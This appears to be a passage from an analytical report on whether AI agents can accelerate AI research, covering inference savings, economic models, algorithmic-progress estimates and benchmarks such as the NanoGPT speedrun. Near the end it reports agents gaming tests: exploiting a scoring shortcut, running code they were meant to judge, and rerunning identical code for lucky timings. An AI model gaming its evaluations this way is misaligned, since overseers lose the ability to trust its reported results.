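| Routing of requests | Earlier routing rules | "Dramatically" lower cost | No figure |

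The last column assumes that each gain applies to all of an agent's computing. If the three gains with figures also multiply, OpenAI can run about 1.7 times as many agents on the same chips. The real number is probably lower, because two of the gains apply only when agents generate text, and agents also read their instructions, files and earlier results. If reading takes half of an agent's computing, the better draft model allows only about 1.07 times as many agents.

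OpenAI does not disclose what share of its traffic each change affects, or how much its engineers would have gained in the same time without the models. The published cases from Google and Meta are even harder to convert into a number of extra agents. Google reported the speedup of AlphaEvolve's attention kernel but not the kernel's share of serving costs, and Meta's KernelEvolve mostly speeds up models used to select ads.

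### Where the freed chips go

Most serving capacity goes to customers, so a developer could also move the chips it saves on serving them to research. Epoch AI puts the cost of serving OpenAI's users in 2024 at $1.8 billion, so a 20% saving would have freed $360 million. If research agents used 1% of the company's $5 billion research and development compute budget, or $50 million, adding the freed $360 million would have paid for about eight times as many agents.

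That is far more than the 1.25-fold gain from making the agents themselves cheaper. But OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than capacity, so customers may well use most of the freed capacity.

Internal use has grown much faster than inference has become cheaper. The share of research compute that goes to internal coding inference rose 100-fold, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that internal agentic token use grew about 22-fold in the same six months. If both figures covered the same work and research compute did not shrink, each token would have needed at least 4.5 times as much compute as before. More likely, the 22-fold figure includes sales, marketing and other teams, whose use grew more slowly.

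Token use grew 22-fold in six months, which is equivalent to growing 25% about every 13 days. The saving from the new kernels therefore covers less than two weeks of growth, and nearly all the additional agents must have come from more chips. OpenAI cautions that these adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

### From more agents to more research effort

Cunningham and colleagues derive the value of extra agents from how a company divides its research budget. If an extra dollar spent on agents produced more research than one spent on staff or experiments, the company should move money to agents until an extra dollar produced the same amount of research wherever it was spent.

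Suppose agents take 10% of the budget. One percent more agents then costs 0.1% of the budget and adds as much as any other 0.1% of spending, which is 0.1% more research effort. The elasticity of research effort with respect to the number of agents therefore equals their share of the cost, which gives:

gain in research effort = cost share of research inference × ln(speedup)

With a 10% share, making inference 1.3 times as fast adds 0.10 × ln(1.3), or about 2.6%. The table gives the result for other shares and speedups, with the logarithms converted back into percentages.

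| Agents' share of research spending | 1.25× speedup | 2× speedup | 10× speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 7.2% | 26% |
| 30% | 6.9% | 23% | 100% |

Developers don't publish this share, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. The share also has to be calculated from total spending, including salaries. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute makes up about two thirds of an AI company's research spending. If agents used 10% of research compute, they would account for only about 7% of research spending.

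The rule also assumes that the company already gives agents the right share of its research compute. A company that increases that share 100-fold in six months probably gave them too little at the start. If so, extra agents are worth more than their cost share implies.

The table is probably too optimistic for large speedups. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) derives the same rule for small gains in a model of research in general, where machines include microscopes as well as AI. In that model, machines' share of spending falls as they become more productive, because the tasks they can't do slow down the rest and take up more of the money.

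The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the result. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a 10% share, a tenfold speedup yields a 15% gain in Jones's formula, compared with 26% in the table, and infinitely fast agents would add only 23%.

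### Duplicated work and human review

More research effort speeds up progress less than proportionally, because agents working in parallel may try the same ideas and repeated runs on one problem tend to find less each time. Tadepalli represents duplication by raising research effort to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 41% faster. The data do not allow a separate estimate of the power.

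Some research has to happen in sequence, however many agents there are. People also remain a bottleneck, for example if they have to choose the problems and review the results. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. As agents take over the tasks they can do, people concentrate on the rest, which then limit the pace of research.

The next table applies this model to a developer whose agents can do half of the tasks, a share chosen for illustration. It uses Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both quantities in the table are multiples of what the human researchers could do without AI.

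| Work the agents can supply | Total research capacity | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | |
| 2 | 2.7 | 36% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 27% |
| 8 | 4.1 | 19% |
| 16 | 4.6 | 13% |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | |

The limit depends heavily on what share of tasks the agents can do. If they could do only 10%, an unlimited number of them would add 31% to research capacity.

### Can agents replace experiments?

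Experiments also need chips, and an agent that has to wait for chips adds little. But more labour could go into choosing experiments carefully and learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace experiment compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that AI contributed no research labour in those years.

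The method uses the price of computing relative to salaries, which fell sharply over the period. If companies respond to a 1% fall in this relative price by raising compute per employee by more than 1%, compute and labour are easy to substitute. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so on this measure a shortage of experiment compute would not stop a growing population of agents from making progress.

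Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the latest model. They counted these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. Because training runs grew so much, the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with people. The estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

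The two versions give opposite answers from the same 27 observations because they make different assumptions about what a researcher needs. The first assumes units of computing, whose price fell, and the second assumes near-frontier experiments, whose price rose. Whitfill and Wu consider the data for the first version better. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the first version's result, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

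Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at one third throughout, so the data can't show how companies adjust that number, which the second version needs to estimate. The fraction is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for other research and development runs in 2024 as for final training runs, although the two figures may define training differently. The staff numbers also include employees who do no research.

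Even a modest change in the elasticity would matter a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if the elasticity were about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The standard formula gives almost the same number if compute and labour start with equal weights, and the table uses those weights for other elasticities.

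| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speedup from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | No limit |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0 | None |

Cheaper inference may itself provide some of the missing experiments. In reinforcement learning, generating answers takes most of the computing, so a faster serving system lets researchers run more trials as well as more agents. This helps less if experiments have to grow with the latest model. If a developer uses the same saving to enlarge its final training run, each near-frontier experiment also gets larger, and the developer can run no more of them than before.

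Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful innovations they produce. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, agents can make progress with little compute. But few organisations can afford the training run needed for a test at the largest scale.

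Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper methods. A developer could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their guesses are weak evidence, but managers know how often their teams wait for chips.

### More workers or better workers

A developer can also increase its AI labour by training a better model. Cunningham and colleagues combine the number and quality of agents in one expression:

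effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the inference compute that runs the agents, and C is the model's capability, defined as *e* raised to its ECI score. γ measures how much the agents' quality counts relative to their number, and is put at about 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, raising the model's ECI score by one point has the same effect as adding 16% to 35% more agents.

On this scale, OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs is worth as much as 0.7 to 1.5 ECI points, or 19 to 39 days of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

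The expression can also be used to compare savings on inference with savings on training. A 1% saving on inference raises effective AI labour by 1%, while a 1% saving that goes into a larger training run adds about 0.065 ECI points, which raises effective AI labour by about 1% to 2%. The training saving can therefore be worth slightly more, but it takes effect only with the next model, and if that model is larger, each agent will cost more to run.

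The range for γ is weakly supported. Cunningham and colleagues infer it from a 2023 report on trading training compute against inference compute, and the calculation combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

The form of the expression is also doubtful. GPT-5 scores 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the expression implies that between 20 and 400 copies of the older model equal one copy of GPT-5. That might be true for tasks both models can do, but not for a task the older model always fails. Tadepalli objects to the general idea that quantity can replace quality, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

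Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. When a model can do more tasks, the same chips must be split among them. If the agents can supply as much work as the human researchers, the ability to do more than half of the tasks adds nothing until inference becomes cheaper or the developer buys more chips.

In this model, progress accelerates only if AI's range of skills and its work per unit of compute both improve fast enough. Tadepalli finds that work per unit of compute is the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations, so cheaper inference may matter more than a wider range of skills. But the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

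The most direct estimate Tadepalli uses is based on the prices of a small set of open models. It suggests that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, not counting hardware improvements. At that rate, OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs equals about ten weeks of progress. The trend also includes gains from smaller models that reach the same score, which kernel improvements can't provide.

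## Separating cost savings from discoveries that raise capability

A faster kernel lets a developer train the same model sooner, while a better architecture, dataset, reinforcement-learning method or optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters as it learns) lets the developer train a better model with the same amount of computation. Both kinds of improvement raise effective compute, but the hardware's maximum speed limits only the gains from faster kernels.

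Suppose a developer has 100 days for a training run and its chips run at an MFU of 40%. New kernels that raise MFU to 80% would double the arithmetic the chips do in that time. A new optimizer could instead halve the arithmetic needed to reach a given capability, with MFU still at 40%. Either change doubles effective compute, which adds about 4.5 ECI points. The developer can't repeat the gain from kernels, because going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter more arithmetic. It might repeat the gain from the optimizer, since nobody knows the least arithmetic that a given capability requires.

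### How fast training methods have improved

Cunningham and colleagues take their estimate of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a statistical analysis of more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. The analysis covers only pre-training and ends before developers began training models to reason at length, so it is best read as a record of past progress.

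*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year. Its model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a feedback loop through software alone, so the estimate can't count as evidence against one.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 analysis, has since raised his estimate. His best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, including post-training. The table adds the estimate from the paper behind the ECI and the 700-fold fall since 2019 in the time needed to match GPT-2's text-prediction error. The ranges are the ones Ho lists.

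| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to match GPT-2 | One small model | 2.5× | None given | 9 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 8 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | 7 months |
| The paper behind the ECI | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× | 5 months |
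| Anson Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. An estimate that covers only pre-training leaves out methods for training models to reason, which by themselves were worth roughly a tenfold cut in pre-training compute. The GPT-2 figure measures training time, so it also includes savings from faster kernels.

The data are also thin, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. One common approach is to compare models of similar capability and measure how quickly their training compute falls. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

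Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 analysis assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly distort the result, and Ho accepts that progress might be up to nine times slower than he had estimated.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

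A tenfold improvement each year also implies, implausibly, that GPT-2's methods would have needed about a million times as much compute to match DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Ho doubts that the algorithms differ enough to explain this, and considers two other explanations: improvements may help more in larger training runs, and much of the progress may have come from better data.

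### Methods that pay off only in large runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce past progress by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. These experiments, called ablations, measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

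Most of the individual changes produced gains of less than 2×. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older architecture called the LSTM, produced a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×. Improvements to training methods can therefore overlap heavily, so multiplying the gains from a list of AI-discovered improvements could also overstate their combined value.

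Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76×, even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, such as better data. The statistical estimate for the same period was 22,000×.

Experiments with models of different sizes accounted for most of the missing progress. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, the analysis extended the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

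| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The second row refers to a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Developers following a 2020 rule put most of any additional compute into larger models, but a 2022 study known as Chinchilla showed that they should increase both in equal proportion. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

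The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the measured progress since then may therefore come from developers applying old discoveries at a larger scale. Suppose a developer discovers nothing new and trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year, with compute growing at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. The design's algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a dense Transformer, because its advantage over the Transformer stays at a factor of two.

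A self-sustaining loop has to work without growth in compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the extra gains from old methods would stop when compute stopped growing, and only new discoveries would raise efficiency. Rates of three- or tenfold a year, measured while compute was growing fast, may therefore be weak evidence of what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed set of chips. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

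The exact multiples are uncertain because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, while the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, about 100,000 times as much. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The study leaves out post-training, and Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, an improvement that scale alone doesn't explain.

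One good reply to the pessimistic conclusion is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing and they needed such methods. A company that expected to have ten times as many chips in two years had little reason to look for the best way to use the ones it had. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute, or an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware, might develop methods that make better use of small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. We can't tell from past data how much such a search would find, because the leading developers have never had to rely on it.

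### Progress from better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that efficiency estimates count gains from better training data as algorithmic progress. His best example is Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to more data and to data that closely match benchmark tasks. By his account, the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it probably from large AI developers.

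Millidge says he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a small version of this test. Patel and Han combined the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

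Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The result supports Millidge, at least for small models. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to. Patel and Han suspect clean data matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making large runs possible, since they kept training stable and fit it into memory. They count kernels such as FlashAttention among these improvements. A kernel that makes longer texts practical to process can therefore raise capability, even though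 it computes the same result as a slower one.

If most progress comes from data, the chance of a feedback loop depends on the kind of data. Filtering web text better is close to a one-time saving, since people write only so much and nobody can filter the same text indefinitely. Post-training data are easier to expand. Developers build practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as copies of websites or computer systems, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design them.

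Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data by training models and comparing them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Millidge is more pessimistic, arguing that if developers have to pay experts to write examples for every skill, progress will be slow and expensive, and the models probably still lack the learning ability a general intelligence would need.

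### What AI agents have found so far

One Anthropic test isolates cost savings by giving each new model code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that the average speedup rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The speedups are this large partly because the original code was slow, and production code has far less room to improve. If the amount of arithmetic stayed the same, the original code ran at less than 2% of the speed its hardware allowed.

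In Autoresearch, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment, and keeps the change only if the model's prediction error falls. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time to reach GPT-2's level fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

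Cutting a training run's time by 11% allows 12% more training per hour. If the gain also held for frontier models, it would equal 38 days of progress when efficiency improves threefold a year, or 18 days when it improves tenfold. That would be a very good result for two days of unattended work.

Nobody has shown that it holds for frontier models. The second model was deeper than the first but still small, and the individual changes were modest. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes another session, which ran for ten and a half hours on one H100 and reduced the error by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates. Each experiment lasted five minutes, and smaller batches allowed more updates in that time. That advantage may disappear when training lasts for months.

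The agent also found that one part of the model lacked regularization, a standard way to keep parameters from growing too large. Skilled people had worked on the code for months without noticing the omission. Oversights like this are worth fixing, but each can be fixed only once.

A method developed in a small experiment can spread to much larger models, as the optimizer Muon did. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, designed it in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, a hobby contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the adjustment across the matrix's directions, whereas the usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 using a version of Muon with an added safeguard against instability.

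So a method can start in a hobby contest and still work at the frontier. This is less surprising if a good optimizer's advantage doesn't depend much on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence that it doesn't when they compared two older optimizers.

AI agents could still have missed Muon. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents ran their own small pre-training experiments, and Muon did worse than AdamW in all six direct comparisons, by 5–12%. The agents may have tuned Muon badly, or its advantage may not appear in experiments like theirs. Either way, an agent that kept only the methods that won its own tests would have rejected one that had already worked in a trillion-parameter run.

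AI agents have also begun to design optimizers. *OPTScientist* (2026) divides the work among agents that propose hypotheses, write optimizers in a restricted programming language, test them and review the results. The restriction lets a compiler reject faulty programs before they use any training compute. It also limits what the agents can invent, although the reviewing agent can extend the language when necessary.

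*RSI-Opt* (2026) is a small experiment, but it comes closer to a feedback loop because it includes repeated self-improvement. A coding agent watches a model train and rewrites the optimizer during the run. Between runs, the system uses what it has learned to improve the policy that guides the agent. Three tasks guided these improvements, and six others tested whether they carried over, three in machine learning and three involving differential equations. On the new machine learning tasks, the benefit peaked early because further rounds increasingly fitted the policy to the original three tasks.

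Part of the difficulty may be that language models search best where they already have relevant knowledge. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compares them with classical search programs, which have no knowledge from training and learn only from the results of their trials. The classical programs did better where the models had little relevant knowledge. On kernels, one classical program won about 70% of comparisons when the input sizes differed from those in the usual benchmark. If the largest gains in capability come from unfamiliar ideas, agents that depend on existing knowledge will have trouble finding them.

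### Anthropic's weak-supervision project

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is the clearest case of AI agents discovering a training method that did not carry over to a production model. The project studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one without picking up the weaker model's mistakes. The same problem would arise if people had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

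Anthropic measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A result of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, the weak model. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion.

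Two researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% after five more days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They made much less progress when they all started from the same place, because they quickly settled on similar ideas.

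Anthropic developed the methods on conversation tasks and then tested the two best on mathematics and coding.

| Method | Conversation | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 97% | 94% | 47% |
| Agents' second best | Not given | 75% | Worse than before |

Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so other ideas might still work. But Anthropic also observes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

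Some agents exploited the test. In mathematics, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. It warns that anyone who uses automated researchers will need tests the agents can't tamper with, and people to inspect the agents' results and methods.

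Anthropic also draws the hopeful conclusion that agents able to run many cheap experiments may not need a researcher's sense of which ideas are promising. In *When AI builds itself*, the company adds that major new ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental work of the kind Claude now does well.

The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this incremental work has contributed little, since the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain they could explain. But improving data mostly takes patient testing, and if Millidge is right about how much data matters, agents don't need another idea as good as the Transformer to speed up progress.

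### Getting better at AI research without getting better at everything

An agent that finds ways to make models more capable may still improve only some of their skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The software feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI systems could keep getting better at optimizing AI while their ability to do other work improves slowly.

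This could happen because optimization is easy to practise. An agent can time a program or measure a model's prediction error within minutes, so developers can generate almost unlimited training tasks with automatic scores. It takes much longer to find out whether a business plan or medical treatment worked, and useful data may be scarce.

The next table uses invented numbers to show a case in which algorithmic efficiency accelerates but broad capability doesn't. Each doubling of efficiency takes half as long as the one before and adds 4 points of narrow capability. The gain in broad capability halves with each doubling.

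| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes | Narrow gain | Narrow gain per month | Broad gain | Broad gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 4 points | 0.33 | 4 points | 0.33 |
| 2nd | 6 months | 4 points | 0.67 | 2 points | 0.33 |
| 3rd | 3 months | 4 points | 1.33 | 1 point | 0.33 |

After the third doubling, the AI systems are improving at AI research four times as fast as at the start, but their progress in other work hasn't sped up. If the broad gains shrank by more than half each time, progress in other work would slow down.

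Cunningham and colleagues use "superelasticity" to mean how the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency changes as efficiency grows. In the table, superelasticity is zero for narrow capabilities and negative for broad ones.

They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably extend to mathematics and much of programming, where answers are also easy to check. The effect on AI companies' revenue could be smaller, since customers pay for useful work. Slower revenue growth would leave less money for chips.

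A narrow loop may also weaken if the next improvement to AI requires broad abilities, such as judging which research question is worth a large training run. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built only to do well on optimization benchmarks might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Either discovery could remove the shortage of data that had kept progress narrow.

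## Testing whether further gains get harder to find

The first improvements an agent makes to software are usually the easiest. If the rest are much harder, each gain takes longer than the last and the feedback loop weakens. The loop can continue if many easy gains remain, or if agents improve faster than the work gets harder.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

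Let λ be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. The developer spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find improvements at rates r_H and r_A per dollar. The share nobody has found yet is:

share remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Spending on agents reduces only the term in the formula that begins with λ, so agents working alone can never bring the remaining share below 1 − λ.

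Suppose agents can find half of the improvements, and find those five times as fast per dollar as people do. The developer should pay for agents until another dollar spent on them would find no more improvements than a dollar spent on people. That happens when the agents have found three quarters of the improvements they can find. In the table, one budget is the cost of reaching that point, and the figures show the share of improvements that remain after the developer spends further budgets.

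| Budgets spent | Agents only | People only | Agents for one budget, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 53.1% | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 43.5% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 33.0% | 27.2% |

Agents remove 37.5% of what remains with their first budget, but only 9.4 percentage points more with a second. People overtake the agents after about 2.4 budgets.

People would need about 1.7 budgets to match what the agents achieve with one, so the agents save the developer 0.7 of a budget. The developer saves this only once, because when people take over again, they find 24% of the remaining gains with each budget, the same share as they would have found without the agents.

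A new model that can reach higher repeats the pattern. If earlier agents have found nearly everything in the lower half of the tree and the next model can reach 60% of it, another 10% of the tree comes within reach at once. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect autonomous agents to advance in jumps, with a stall after each one. Total progress may still look smooth, because developers release models often and AI also helps human researchers directly. The usual economic models instead treat AI as a multiplier on researchers' productivity or as a replacement for researchers, and both imply a lasting speedup.

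The apple-picking model can also produce a feedback loop. In a second version, each generation of agents finds everything within its reach, and the total found so far determines how far the next generation can reach. Progress then sustains itself without further human work if:

f(λ) × β > 1

Here f(λ) is the density of improvements just above the agents' current reach, and β is how much each improvement adds to the next generation's reach. Suppose β is 2, so that finding 1% of all improvements adds 2 points of reach. If raising the agents' reach by one point uncovers 0.6% of all improvements, the next generation's reach rises by 1.2 points, and the gains grow. If it uncovers only 0.4%, the reach rises by 0.8 points, and the gains shrink. Agents could therefore accelerate through a dense part of the tree and slow down above it. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as a proof of concept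 and do not estimate f(λ) or β.

They roughly estimate how far agents could improve a well-optimized algorithm in March 2026, but give the figure as about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. In either case, running the agent twice does not double the gain.

Agents can beat the best people on problems within their reach. Cunningham and Shetty cite TTT-Discover, a January 2026 method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. It produced a kernel more than 15% better than the best human versions for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The kernel engineers who had set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best human solutions, "but executed better".

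### A public record of 77 improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced the Muon optimizer, is a useful test because its whole history is public. Contestants race to train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s until its prediction error on unseen web text falls to 3.28. Each record builds on the code of the one before. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

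In April 2026, METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help classify every record by how obvious its idea was and where the idea came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a software library, produced a 21-fold speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs, including Muon, account for the remaining factor of only about 1.5.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7× |
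| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× |

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while about a third of the later ones were inventions. Contestants seem to have used up most of the ready-made ideas in the first eight months. But the classification also suggests that an agent with no deep ideas of its own could make much of the progress, as long as other people keep publishing ideas it can borrow.

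Four of the records credit both an AI agent and a person. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but finds them similar to recent human contributions. With only four cases, we can't tell whether agents' ideas are shallower than people's. The teams also didn't disclose how much compute they used, and the contest's history doesn't include failed attempts.

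### What a 1% gain costs people and agents

In July 2026, METR directly compared the costs of using people and an agent by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people when spending is below that amount, and less when it is above. In the apple-picking example, the horizon is 2.4 budgets.

For the comparison, METR estimated what a 1% speedup costs when people find it. Two experienced contestants told METR that they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussions, then scaled the estimates up to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1% for the records since January 2025, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to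 $2,500.

The records could easily have taken more time than estimated, because the estimate leaves out background thinking and discussion. One of the two contestants put his at about 500 hours over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the estimated average of 24 hours for the six records.

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from record 78, which had a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments used 70–90% of the money in most runs.

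All the agents appeared to make progress, but training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will report a gain even if it has improved nothing. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. In one optimization task that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview exploited this noise more deliberately, running about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement.

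GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% speedup, or $2,500 per 1%. At that rate, the six models' horizons range from $0 to about $3,000. A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, so the speedups themselves are more reliable than the horizons.

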